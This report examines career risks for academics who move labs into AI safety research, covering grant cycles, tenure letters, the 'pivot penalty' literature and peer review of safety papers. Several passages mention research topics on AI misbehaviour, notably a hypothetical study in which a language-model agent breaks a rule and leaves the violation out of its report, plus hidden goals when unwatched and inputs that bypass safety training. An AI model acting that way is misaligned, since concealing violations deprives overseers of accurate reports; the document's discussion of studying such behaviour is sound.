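# Career risks for academics who turn their labs toward AI safety research

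## How an academic lab is funded, judged and staffed

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (trying to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend), interpretability (studying what goes on inside a model), robustness (trying to keep a model's behaviour stable when its inputs are strange or hostile) and evaluation (measuring what a model can and will do). Some researchers care most about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, while others work on the failures of systems already in use.

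Companies do much of the research on AI safety, but universities train the people who lead it. According to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the vast majority of research leads in the field have a PhD. A computer science professor who wants to supervise those PhDs usually has to move an existing group away from another topic. That puts at risk tenure, the next grant, the reception of the group's papers and the jobs that students get. A postdoc (a researcher on a short contract after a doctorate) who changes topic has no tenure case to lose yet, but also has less to fall back on.

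The size of these risks depends on how a lab normally works. The principal investigator is the academic who leads the group, wins its grants and is accountable for them. PhD students do most of the hands-on research, sometimes alongside a postdoc or two. Successful groups range from one or two students to more than ten, according to *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), guidance for the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments and labs.

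### Who pays the students

Most computer science PhD students in the United States pay no tuition and receive a stipend. Teaching assistants earn the stipend by teaching for the department, and research assistants earn it by doing research for a principal investigator, who pays them from a grant. According to the University of Vermont's *CEMS Graduate Support Details FY27* (2026), the college's own budget covers teaching assistants, while the outside grant covers externally funded research assistants. Fellowships, which follow the student, make up most of the rest. Among people who finished computing doctorates in the United States in 2024, 58% had relied mainly on research assistantships or traineeships.

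Most students are paid from their adviser's grant. If it runs out, they can teach instead (and do less research), find another adviser or leave. Postdocs can rarely teach instead.

Federal money, the main outside source for American labs, has become less dependable. A letter in The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, linked a smaller pot of money for research assistants' stipends to a 16% drop in campus research charged to federal grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency behind much basic computing research, had $8.75 billion for 2026, and the administration asked for $3.96 billion for 2027, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026). Congress does not have to follow the request, but a professor planning a change of direction has to allow for the possibility that it will.

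### The grant cycle

An ordinary NSF grant to a single computer science professor lasts about three years, and the agency's CAREER award, for faculty without tenure, lasts five. The median computer science doctorate takes 5.7 years from the start of the programme, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile*. The grant that first pays for a student therefore usually ends before the student graduates, and the adviser has to win another.

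Under *Chapter V*, the part of NSF's proposal guide on renewals, a renewal proposal competes with all other proposals, and the applicant must develop it as fully as a first application. The applicant must also report the results of the earlier grant and name the graduate students who worked on it. An alternative format replaces the usual 15-page project description with a plan of up to four pages, an account of the people trained, and copies of no more than six papers from the earlier grant or closely related work. A principal investigator cannot use this shorter format twice in a row.

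Both formats favor labs that stay on the same topic. A lab that spent its last grant on computer vision and now proposes to study deception in language models can show that it finishes what it starts, but its six best papers are weak evidence that it can do the new work. If it changed topic halfway through the grant, it has fewer papers to report on the old topic and only a few on the new one.

### An invented lab

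The cases in later sections are easier to compare against one budget, so here is an invented American lab:

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Four PhD students at $90,000 each | $360,000 |
| One postdoc | $110,000 |
| Computing | $80,000 |
| Total | $550,000 |

The $90,000 student figure covers stipend, benefits and tuition, but actual costs vary by a factor of two. The UAB School of Engineering's *FY27 Proposal Budget Resources* (2026), from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, lists a minimum of $50,588 a year for a PhD student. *Research Funding @ US Universities*, a post by University of Michigan professor Duraisamy (2026), gives a cost of about $110,000, up from $70,000 in 2013. Michigan's published rates fall in between. A half-time research assistant earns at least $40,007 over twelve months, plus about 26% in benefits, according to University of Michigan-Dearborn estimates. The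 University of Michigan's *Average GSRA Tuition Rates* add $15,490 for each of two engineering terms and $8,268 for a spring-summer term. The total is roughly $89,700, which supports the $90,000 figure.

The budget's figure for the postdoc is fairly high. New computing PhDs who took American postdocs in 2024 expected a median salary of $70,000, or about $88,000 with benefits at Alabama's rate of 26.3%. But a machine-learning lab that competes with company salaries may well have to pay more, and using the lower figure would only reduce the total to about $530,000. The $80,000 for computing is an assumption. Some safety projects need little more than access to a commercial model, while others train their own models and could spend that much in a month. The budget also leaves out overhead, the percentage that universities add to grants for buildings and administration.

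The hypothetical lab is well funded. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* puts median outside research spending in 2025 at $10.8 million for American departments with 26 to 50 tenure-track faculty, or roughly $220,000 to $420,000 per professor. If the lab relied on three-year grants of $600,000, it would need nearly three at a time and would have to replace one about every year.

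### Tenure and the outside letters

Tenure is a permanent appointment that a university can end only in exceptional cases, such as misconduct or the closure of a whole programme. An American assistant professor on the tenure track usually has about six years to earn it and has to leave if they fail. The university normally reviews their progress halfway through. Under the University of Rochester's *Appendix III—3rd Year Reappointment, Tenure, and Promotion Guidelines*, a department should not reappoint someone in the third year if it seriously doubts that they can build a successful tenure case within three more years.

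In the final review, the candidate submits papers and statements on research, teaching and service. The department asks senior researchers elsewhere for written assessments, called external letters, and then votes. A university committee and the senior administration decide after that. *Review of External Promotion & Tenure Review Letters* explains that the letters matter so much because many of the people who vote higher up do not know the candidate's specialty and need an expert to tell them how good the work is and whether it has influenced the field. *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) recommends four or five letters for a promotion, while UC Santa Cruz treats five or six as reasonable.

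This process causes trouble for academics who have changed topic because it compares them with others in a field the committee picks. NYU asks whether the candidate is among the strongest in the field compared with people at a similar point in their careers. A professor who moved to AI safety in year three has three years of work in whichever field the committee picks, while rivals have six.

Finding independent letter writers is also difficult. University of Arizona (2025) rules do not count a letter as independent if its writer has co-written a paper or grant proposal with the candidate in the last five years, or was ever the candidate's adviser, mentor or close co-worker. This hardly matters in a big field, but 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that only around 300 people worldwide worked on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI. The field has grown since, but many of its senior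 people work at companies. The quickest way into a new field is to write papers with people already established in it, but this rules out those co-authors as independent letter writers until after the tenure decision.

A university can ease this by accepting some letters from company researchers, which Amato and colleagues strongly recommend. Practice varies, though. UC Santa Cruz wants letters from non-academic sources in addition to the usual academic ones, so they can't replace missing academic letters.

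### Conference papers and workshop papers

In most sciences the prestigious publication is a journal article, but in computer science it is usually a paper at a large conference, where reviewers judge the full text and may accept fewer than one submission in five. Amato and colleagues rate such papers as equal to journal articles or better. Swarthmore College's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines* do the same, with an allowance for subfields that work differently. In machine learning the main venues are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and hiring and tenure committees usually look for main-conference papers there.

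A workshop is a smaller event attached to the conference, often lasting a day, where people who share a topic present early work. Reviewing is light and acceptance is much easier, so a committee learns less from an acceptance. 80,000 Hours suggests that an applicant to a top-20 machine-learning PhD programme probably needs something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author conference paper. A workshop paper is therefore decent evidence of promise in someone who has not started a doctorate, but it helps much less for someone trying to finish one or for an assistant professor.

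As Amato and colleagues note, a paper's venue is only a proxy for its quality, because weak papers appear in strong venues and strong papers in weak ones. They want evaluators to read a few representative papers. They concede that the field has become so broad, and researchers publish so much, that peers may be unable to assess a full record, and that counting publications has become more common as a result. Counting hurts a group that has just changed topic, because it usually publishes less for a while.

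### Britain and Canada

The British system removes some of the pressure. Parliament ended tenure for new appointments in 1988. A new lecturer is on probation, commonly for three to five years, with agreed targets, and then holds an open-ended post. Lecturers don't face a single up-or-out vote that depends on outside letters. British PhD students mostly live on studentships, which are fixed-length stipends from a university or doctoral training centre, usually for three or four years. When a grant ends, the postdoc is normally the first to lose their job.

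Canada has a tenure track much like the American one, but its basic federal grant works differently. The Discovery Grant, from the country's science and engineering council, normally lasts five years and supports a programme of research, so its holder can change direction partway through. It is too small to fund a large lab. The five Canadian departments that answered the Computing Research Association survey in 2025 had median outside research spending of CA$5.3 million, against US$9.2 million for American departments.

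### Three kinds of pivot

A pivot is a change in what a researcher or lab works on, and some pivots are far more disruptive than others. For example, a group might start out studying adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations that make a classifier misread them.

The group could keep running the same experiments, relabel them as safety research and apply for safety funding. This can be honest. 80,000 Hours lists adversarial examples, interpretability and backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model) among academic topics that could matter a great deal for preventing a catastrophe, though researchers in these areas often never use the word "safety". Relabelling disrupts little, since the letter writers, conferences and students' skills stay the same. The main danger is that a safety funder sees no change in the work and declines to pay for it.

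The lab could move to a nearby topic and look for inputs that get a language model to ignore its safety training. Its methods would still apply and many of its reviewers would be the same, but its students would have to learn a new kind of model, and some of its old results would no longer be useful.

The lab could instead redirect the whole group, for example to studying whether an AI agent will pursue hidden goals when nobody is watching. The group then has to learn a new literature and drop half-finished projects, and the people refereeing its work will not know the lab's head. The pivot penalty, the measured fall in a paper's impact as it moves further from its author's earlier work, should be largest in this case.

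These categories blur in practice, and a professor can pass through all of them over five years. People who warn about "moving into safety" often don't say which one they mean, including the academics who said in 2022 that safety work endangers a career.

### How one risk feeds the next

Suppose an assistant professor heads the invented lab and redirects all of it at the start of year two. The first setbacks are likely to come at peer review. Safety researchers strongly disagree about which approaches are good, so even a sympathetic reviewer may think the project pointless. At an acceptance rate of 20%, three main-conference submissions have about an even chance of all being rejected (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51, if the decisions are independent). The group then presents the work at a workshop and resubmits it some months later.

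Then a grant comes up for renewal, and the lab has only thin results to report in its proposal. Losing a three-year, $600,000 grant costs the lab $200,000 a year, enough to fund two students and a little computing. Universities keep bridge funding for such gaps, and the department may find the students teaching work, but teaching leaves them less time to write the papers the next proposal needs.

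Students enter the job market with the same record. Of the people who earned computer science doctorates in the United States in 2024, 21.4% were still looking for a position when surveyed, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans*. Its figures imply that only about 9% went straight into a tenure-track job. Amato and colleagues report that a third of new assistant professors in 2024 had done a postdoc, up from 15% in 2018. Two years of workshop papers is a real handicap for a student who wants to be a professor. Prospective students ask where a lab's graduates ended up, so poor placements make it harder to recruit good people, which weakens the lab's papers a few years later.

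By year six, the outside academics who write letters for a tenure case see the professor's whole record at once. A professor who already had tenure would keep the job with the same record, but could still lose grants and students.

University rules and national surveys document each step in this sequence, but the strength of the links between steps is inferred, and direct evidence on safety pivots is scarce. Some links may not hold in every case. A targeted call, a funding competition limited to a topic the funder has chosen, may reward a new direction that an ordinary panel would mark down. Most students also do not need to impress a hiring committee of professors. According to the Computing Research Association, 61.7% of the American computing PhDs of 2025 whose jobs are known went to industry, and a company with a safety team may value a good workshop paper on the right subject. Tenure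 is harder to protect, because the university decides it once and relies mostly on the judgment of other academics.

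## What 25.8 million papers show about changing research direction

The best measurements of the downsides of changing topic cover science as a whole, and hardly any of the papers behind them are about AI safety. The largest study, *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025), analysed 25.8 million scientific papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents. It found that new work has less impact the further it is from what its author did before. Whether this should worry the head of a machine-learning lab depends on how the study measured that distance, because the measure gives odd results in machine learning.

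### Scoring a pivot

Hill and colleagues used the journals a paper cites as a proxy for its topic. They compared these journals with those the same author had cited in earlier papers. They converted the references on each side into shares, such as 60% to one journal and 40% to another, and defined pivot size as one minus the cosine similarity of the two sets of shares.

The cosine similarity is the sum of each journal's old share times its new share, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared shares. The similarity is 1 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 0 if the old and new lists have no journal in common. Pivot size is 1 minus the similarity, so it runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete change).

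Suppose the invented lab used to work on language processing, and that it now writes one paper on AI safety and another on AI governance (the laws and institutions that control AI):

| Share of references to | Earlier papers | Safety paper | Governance paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language venues | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Machine-learning venues | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| A new safety venue | 0% | 20% | 0% |
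| Law journals | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Pivot size | | 0.15 | 0.94 |

For the safety paper, the products add up to 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.38. The lengths are √(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.72 and √(0.3² + 0.5² + 0.2²) = 0.62. The similarity is 0.38 / (0.72 × 0.62), or about 0.85, so the pivot size is about 0.15. The governance paper overlaps with the earlier work only in machine learning, where the product is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so its similarity is about 0.06 and its pivot size is about 0.94.

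A score of 0.15 is low. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same measure for about 20,600 established American scientists and found an average of roughly 0.5 in ordinary years. Much of that average is probably noise, since one paper with forty references can't match the whole mix of journals its author has cited over several years.

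The example also understates the lab's pivot size by grouping venues together. Suppose 30% of the lab's earlier references went to each of two language conferences and 20% to each of two machine-learning conferences. The safety paper cites only one of the language conferences (30%) and splits its machine-learning references 10% and 40%. The broad shares are the same as in the table, but the pivot size rises from 0.15 to 0.32, which is still well below the governance paper's.

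### How much worse the distant papers did

Hill and colleagues call a paper a hit if it is in the top 5% of its field and publication year for citations. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* reports that papers closest to their authors' earlier work became hits 7.4% of the time, and those furthest from it 2.2% of the time. Patents followed a similar pattern, so the penalty is less likely to be just a quirk of how academics cite each other.

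Suppose an assistant professor publishes 30 papers before the tenure decision. If each has an independent 7.4% chance of becoming a hit, there is about a 10% chance that none does. If each has a 2.2% chance, that rises to about 51%. These rates are the two extremes, and few people would write all 30 papers at either one.

Papers far from a researcher's earlier work are also harder to publish. Hill and colleagues followed preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, and found that the highest-pivot preprints were 35% less likely to end up published. If the same drop applied to each submission to a conference that accepts 20% of papers, the acceptance rate would fall to 13%, and the chance that three submissions all fail would rise from about one in two to two in three. This is a guess, because the 35% refers to eventual publication and authors can resubmit, though a tenure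 clock limits how often.

Weaker researchers may change topic more often, which could explain the gap between the most and least distant papers in all of science. Hill and colleagues therefore compared papers by the same person. Physics World reports that low-pivot work was "2.1% more likely" to produce a hit and high-pivot work 1.8% less likely. These figures are almost certainly percentage points. An average paper has a 5% chance of being a hit, so relative changes of that size would only move the chance between about 4.9% and 5.1%, which doesn't fit the steep decline that Hill and colleagues describe. If they are percentage points, the gap is 3.9 points within one person's work and 5.2 points across everyone, so differences between people explain about a quarter of the raw gap.

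This still doesn't prove that pivoting lowers impact. Researchers may leave a topic because they have run out of ideas there, or may give a side project in a new field less time and fewer students. Retractions offer a partial test. When a journal retracts a paper, researchers who were building on it have a reason to change direction that has little to do with their own ability. Hill and colleagues found that these researchers moved further from their earlier work and that the impact of their papers fell. Losing a result they relied on could have hurt their papers even if they hadn't changed direction, but the finding makes it harder to argue that pivots are linked to lower impact only because struggling researchers choose them.

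Hill and colleagues also found the penalty in every group they checked, regardless of career stage, productivity, number of collaborators or funding.

- **Career stage.** One might expect a young researcher, with less invested in the old field, to pay less for leaving it. But the penalty appears even very early in careers, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists face ‘pivot penalty’ for changing research focus* (2025). It may also cost young researchers more in practice, because a tenured professor can wait for the citations to recover.
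- **Funding.** Grant money did not remove the penalty. A safety grant would pay the lab's students while they learn the new topic, but on this evidence it would not make reviewers and readers receive the papers as warmly as they received the old ones. The finding covers grants in general, though, and says little about a programme that deliberately supports newcomers.

The penalty has also grown over the decades, so an average over 1970 to 2015 may understate what a pivot costs now.

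### Why leaving costs so much

According to *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026), Hill and colleagues' results support the explanation that researchers leave behind expertise, reputation and professional networks when they change fields. They know less about the new topic, and fewer people there know or trust them.

If the main problem is a lack of expertise, a lab should move slowly and learn first, but if it is reputation, the lab should keep publishing where people know it. A machine-learning lab can do both, because it can send its safety papers to the conferences where it has always published.

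According to Times Higher Education, the researchers think high-impact papers mostly combine earlier knowledge in conventional ways and add a small dose of something unusual. Papers from large pivots draw less on these conventional combinations. In Physics World, Dashun Wang, one of the study's leaders, advised researchers to anchor new work in the conventions of either the old field or the new one. A lab that used to study adversarial images could follow this advice by writing its first safety papers as attacks on language models, with the threat models and success rates that its old reviewers expect.

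Wang also wants institutions to provide funding or protected time, and to pair newcomers with established scholars. The evidence for pairing is mixed, since the penalty persisted whether or not people worked in teams. Pairing can also cause problems for untenured professors, because many universities won't accept a recent co-author as an independent letter writer.

A scientist who has crossed fields argued in Undark (2025) that pivoting is central to innovation and that penalising exploration feels "deeply anti-intellectual", but conceded that the famous successes aren't typical of people who pivot. *Nature*'s editors wrote that science should encourage and reward people who explore new fields, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*. Both may be right about how universities should behave, but a professor facing a tenure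 vote still has to plan for the current penalty.

### A hot topic did not cancel the penalty

AI safety has drawn far more attention and money since 2022, so the old averages might no longer apply if a popular topic benefits everyone who joins it. The COVID-19 pandemic is the best available test of this idea, because interest in the topic was extreme and people from many fields moved into it almost at once.

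Hill and colleagues compared 83,000 COVID-19 papers from 2020 with 2.63 million other papers from that year. The COVID-19 papers had more impact than average and appeared in better journals. But among researchers who took up COVID-19, those whose earlier work was further from the subject did worse, and this pivot penalty offset most of the advantage. Times Higher Education reports that papers by researchers who switched to COVID-19 had a hit rate 61% lower than similar papers from the same period by researchers who had not pivoted.

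That is close to the gap in the main data, where the share falls by 70%, from 7.4% to 2.2%. The two comparisons are built differently, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but there is little sign that a hot topic protects newcomers. The premium seems to go mostly to people already working in nearby fields. In 2020 these were virologists and epidemiologists, and in AI safety they would be the labs that already worked on robustness, interpretability or language models.

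However, the pandemic probably overstates the risks of moving into AI safety. Researchers had weeks to retrain, and many came from fields with little connection to infectious disease. A computer science lab can make the move over two years, working on neighbouring topics along the way. The 2020 papers also had little time to gather citations, while a tenure committee looks back over several years.

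### What the score misses in AI safety

A disruptive pivot can get a low score if it stays inside machine learning, as the invented lab's 0.15 illustrates. If the lab dropped language processing and redirected the whole group to studying whether AI agents pursue hidden goals, the change would be very disruptive. Its pivot size would still be small because the new papers would mostly cite work from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, as before. A professor who takes up AI governance would get a very high score.

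The 2.2% hit rate describes moves more like the governance paper than like most labs' moves into technical safety. The data would put a technical pivot in the lower part of the range, with a modest penalty. This is reassuring if the penalty comes mainly from facing unfamiliar reviewers and readers, but less so if it comes from not knowing the subject, because the lab has that problem whatever it cites.

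The score is even harder to interpret because the measure is defined on journals, while machine-learning papers mostly cite conference papers and preprints, and safety papers often cite blog posts and online forums as well. The calculation treats a conference like a journal if the database files its proceedings under one name, but an online forum usually has no entry at all. If the 20% of references to a new safety venue were forum posts and dropped out of the data, the safety paper's pivot size would fall from 0.15 to about 0.10, even though those references show the lab's change of direction most clearly.

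The definition of a hit raises a similar problem. A paper is a hit if it reaches the top 5% of the field the database assigns it to. If a safety paper is assigned to machine learning as a whole, it has to compete with popular papers on new models and training methods. A respected paper on detecting deception could miss the top 5% and still be one of the best known among the few hundred people who care most about the topic. Which comparison counts for tenure depends on who writes the letters.

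The data also stop in 2015, before language models became the main subject of safety research and before most of the field's funding and venues existed. They can't show whether those changes have reduced the penalty for moving into the field.

Some of these weaknesses also came up in an outside review of the working paper that preceded the *Nature* article. Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, summarise the views of the single evaluator they recruited, who praised the data and the breadth of the finding but raised several concerns:

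- **Journals instead of fields.** The evaluator questioned the choice to measure distance by journals. The language-processing lab shows why this matters: it can change subject completely without changing venues, or change venues without changing subject.
- **The timing of rewards.** Papers from a new direction may simply take longer to gather citations. If so, the penalty is partly a delay. A delay matters less to science than a permanent loss, but to an assistant professor with six years it can be just as harmful.
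- **Changing journal preferences.** If journals came to favour some kinds of work over others, the trend could look like a growing penalty for movers.
- **Benefits that the study did not explore.** A pivot may open up better problems, or help other researchers who build on the newcomer's methods. Citations to the newcomer's own papers capture only part of this.

None of these concerns seems strong enough to explain away a gap that appears across fields, in patents and within individual careers. But they make it less certain that the gap is the same size in AI safety, and the journal problem is the most serious of them.

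### Changing field before the doctorate

A lab that turns to safety also attracts different applicants. Some will come from physics, mathematics or philosophy and will be changing fields themselves. Xiang and colleagues studied 171,347 PhD applications to one large American public university between 2013 and 2023. They used the vocabulary of about ten million abstracts to measure the distance between the field of each applicant's last degree and the field of the doctoral programme. The distance was 0.07 from computer hardware to computing theory, 0.32 from physics to astronomy, and 0.64 from psychology to neuroscience.

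About 38.5% of applicants applied outside their previous field. After adjusting for grades, test scores, the rank of the undergraduate institution and other characteristics, Xiang and colleagues found that the average pivot, with a distance of 0.305, was associated with a 5.3% lower chance of admission. Because the overall admission rate was 15.0%, that is a drop of only 0.8 percentage points, or eight fewer offers per thousand applications. A grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale was associated with about the same drop.

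The effect after admission looks more serious for a lab. Pivoters had a 10.7% lower graduation hazard, meaning that at any point in the programme, a pivoter still enrolled was 10.7% less likely to graduate at that point than a comparable student who had stayed in their field. Pivoters therefore finish later or leave without the degree more often. Either would hurt a principal investigator whose grants last three years and whose students already take longer than that to graduate.

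Xiang and colleagues also checked whether the students who switched made up for this with better research. They found no reliable difference in publications or citations, on average or among the top 20%. This is weaker evidence than the graduation result, because the researchers matched students to publication records largely by name and counted students they couldn't find as having published nothing.

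A letter from someone in the target field may help applicants. The admission penalty per unit of distance was 0.035 for applicants without such a letter and 0.009, about three-quarters smaller, for those with one. The difference was statistically significant under two alternative measures of distance but not under the main one, so the evidence of a benefit is only suggestive. A philosophy graduate who wants to join a safety lab could still reasonably spend a summer working with a computer scientist first, because the experience is valuable in itself and the letter might help.

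These results come from one university, and Xiang and colleagues don't claim that changing field caused the slower graduation, since people who do so may differ in ways that grades don't capture. The distance also depends only on degree subjects, so a computer science graduate who applies to a computer science PhD to work on AI safety has a distance of zero, even if their supervisor changed topic the month before. The study is therefore informative about recruits from other disciplines, but provides little evidence about students already in a lab when its head changes direction.

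### When the old topic becomes a liability

Keeping the same research direction is sometimes risky, though the comparisons so far treat it as the safe option. In November 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to scrutiny of scientists with ties to China. Li and colleagues followed 6,926 US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese co-authors between 2009 and 2013. They matched them with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors came from other countries, and compared how the two groups' funding changed after 2018.

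The scientists with Chinese collaborators received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the comparison group, and their number of federal grants also fell. The direction of the funding effect is more certain than its size. Typical funding on the logarithmic scale that Li and colleagues used corresponds to only about $5,000 a year, which suggests that many scientists had no federal grant in a given year. Percentage effects on that scale can depend heavily on how the analysis handles years with no funding.

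Among scientists who made larger pivots, those with Chinese collaborators did not differ significantly from the comparison group in federal funding, while scientists with such collaborators who stayed with their old topics lost more funding. Pivoting was still associated with fewer citations, consistent with Hill and colleagues' finding. The scientists who pivoted seem to have given up some impact for funding, which can be sensible for a lab with students to pay.

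In Li and colleagues' model, pivoting by scientists outside the affected group, or before 2019, was associated with slightly less federal funding, about 2.7% less a year for every 0.1 increase in pivot size. Changing topic helped only once the old position had become a disadvantage. For a professor considering AI safety, the funding case for moving is therefore strongest if their present area is already losing money, as some computing topics may be with American science budgets under pressure. Xiang and colleagues also cite work by the economist Kyle Myers showing that scientists avoid large changes of topic even when a funder offers substantial grants for them.

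Pivoting did not significantly protect scientists of Asian descent, and only the more senior half of the sample benefited from it. In the fields that lost the most people, such as particle physics and nanotechnology, pivoting was associated with larger losses. This is a concern for computing, because Li and colleagues found that departures from research were concentrated in engineering and computing, mathematics and the physical sciences.

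Li and colleagues' "junior" scientists were more established than typical assistant professors. Everyone in the sample had held a grant and had been publishing since at least 2013, and the average scientist had published a first paper more than 20 years earlier, so many of the junior half must already have had tenure. If changing topic did little to protect their funding, an assistant professor with one grant and a short record has even less reason to expect it to help.

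## Safety papers in peer review, from a 2022 workshop to dedicated tracks

A machine-learning lab that moves into technical safety research can keep submitting to its usual conferences, so the risk to its members' careers depends a lot on how reviewers there treat the new topic. In 2022 many academics expected reviewers to reject it. The main conferences have since accepted far more safety papers, but the best counts leave out rejected papers, so it is hard to say whether a safety paper is more or less likely to be accepted than any other.

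### What researchers expected in 2022

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations, from short chats beside a poster to invited talks. Hobbhahn was a PhD student in Tübingen, Germany, and most of the others were PhD students too. They knew that safety was not an established academic field and thought that anyone who worked on it might fail to publish or lose the respect of other academics. Students need papers to finish a doctorate and more to get a good postdoc, so few were willing to drop a topic that was already producing papers.

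Listeners took Hobbhahn less seriously when the pitch began with existential risk than when it began with a technical problem, such as how little anyone understands about what happens inside a neural network. Many asked how they could contribute, but often they wanted to relabel their current topic as safety research and keep working on it. Hobbhahn found it most helpful to suggest small steps from someone's existing work, such as moving from reinforcement learning (training by reward) to designing better rewards.

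Postdocs and professors were the most dismissive, but Hobbhahn talked to only a handful of professors and warned readers not to take this as strong evidence. The whole account is testimony from an advocate trying to interest people in the subject.

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment. They were split on the basic argument for alignment research, that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that this is dangerous. Of the 55 who answered a question about working on alignment themselves, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of those said they would first need more knowledge, a more specific problem or better incentives. Gates tended to skip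 the question with people who rejected the arguments, so the true share of interested researchers was probably lower than 13 in 55.

Gates's interviews are better evidence about peer review than Hobbhahn's conversations, because the people who submit to NeurIPS and ICML also review for them. If half of all reviewers reject the argument that motivates a paper, a paper with three randomly chosen reviewers has a 7 in 8 chance (1 − 0.5³) of getting at least one who rejects it. This isn't the paper's chance of being rejected, since a reviewer can reject the argument and still like the experiments, but it suggests why authors might have wanted to leave the argument out.

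About three years later, attitudes had changed. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the old attitude to the suspicion people feel toward someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says academia has no shortage of students for it. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds many safety groups, though the article is mostly critical of the field. Krueger and Saphra both work on these topics, so they probably meet more enthusiasts than the average professor does.

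### How a safety paper fails in review

Suppose the hypothetical lab from earlier sections tests whether a language-model agent will break a rule during a task and then leave the violation out of its report. The students write 40 scenarios, and the agent does both in 12 of them.

Most machine-learning reviewers look for a new method that beats older ones on a benchmark, or standard test. The whole field doesn't trust any one test for this kind of concealment, so a reviewer has to decide whether the paper's 40 home-made scenarios measure it. That takes more expertise and time than checking a table of scores. The paper also contains no new algorithm, and some reviewers value careful measurement of how existing systems fail less than a new method.

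Vocabulary can cause trouble too. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post searched for some safety terms and found them only on blogs and on LessWrong, the forum where much of the field's early discussion took place. Other terms already had a different meaning in academic work. A reviewer who sees "scheming" for the first time may take it for a loose metaphor, so the lab has to use part of a short paper to define it.

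Finally, the reviewer may work in a field other than safety. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR 2026 had 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews, or nearly four reviews per paper. A conference of that size is bound to send some papers to people who don't know the subject. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020), an analysis of ICLR reviews, speculates that authors saw their scores swing so much between conferences because researchers from many backgrounds had joined the field, so a paper's reviewers often valued different things from its authors.

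#### Do reviewers punish novelty?

The best experiment on how reviewers treat novelty used grant proposals rather than papers. Organisers normally choose reviewers who suit a proposal, which makes it hard to tell whether a low score reflects the proposal or the type of reviewer. Boudreau and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by assigning medical research proposals to reviewers at random. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. So a safety paper may lose points for being unusual, but an outsider won't necessarily mark it lower than a specialist would.

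By contrast, Liu and colleagues describe a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human reviewers were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as more novel. GPT-4o, a language model, did not show this preference. Neither study covered machine-learning conferences, so the claim that reviewers there penalize unfamiliar safety work is based on analogy and on authors' complaints.

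The growing use of AI in reviewing could make the Austrian result more relevant. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) estimates that language models had written or substantially changed about 11% of the review text for ICLR 2024 papers on fairness, safety and privacy, about the same share as for most other topics. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison in which language models focused more on technical validity and less on novelty than human experts did. A lab whose main contribution is a new question would be at a disadvantage if many of its reviewers relied on these tools.

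Liu and colleagues also use game theory to model what happens when reviewing becomes a burden. Authors choose between low-risk papers written to please reviewers and riskier exploratory ones, while reviewers choose between reading carefully and judging quickly by surface signs of quality. Under some conditions, the community can settle into either of two stable states, one where careful reviewers reward exploration and one where hurried reviewers reward papers that look right. In both, neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. The model's inputs are made up and it doesn't predict what any particular conference will do, but it gives a reason why rising submission numbers could hurt unfamiliar topics in particular.

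#### The claim that "cannot publish" is rarely true

Not everyone accepted that safety work was hard to publish. In 2022 Krueger, then about a year into a faculty post at Cambridge, wrote an online post about academic and industry careers in safety. One commenter replied that people often said you "cannot publish" on some topic, but that this was rarely true. The commenter said authors had to work harder to explain the idea and justify their claims, and thought this was good practice anyway. The commenter conceded that computer science is too dismissive of speculative work and puts too much weight on new algorithms.

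In the same discussion, another participant pointed out that nobody sees the progress that strict standards prevent, which is the main weakness of the counterclaim. A researcher who has published safety papers knows about the ones that were accepted, and perhaps some that were rejected, but not about the projects that other people abandoned before writing anything. Still, a lab can easily test the commenter's advice by rewriting a rejected paper for the next deadline and seeing whether the reviews change.

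#### The same complaint from social-impact research

Researchers who apply AI to problems such as homelessness and child malnutrition have long made similar complaints. Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 of them between March and August 2025 for *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*. One recalled that early on, with no venue for such work, the only option was to "smuggle it in" as the application section of a methods paper, which meant adding improvements to the method that weren't really useful. One co-author had included trivial theorems to satisfy traditional reviewers. A safety lab could do the same, for example by presenting the concealment study as a new method for detecting concealment, but it would then spend much of its time on a detector it may not care about.

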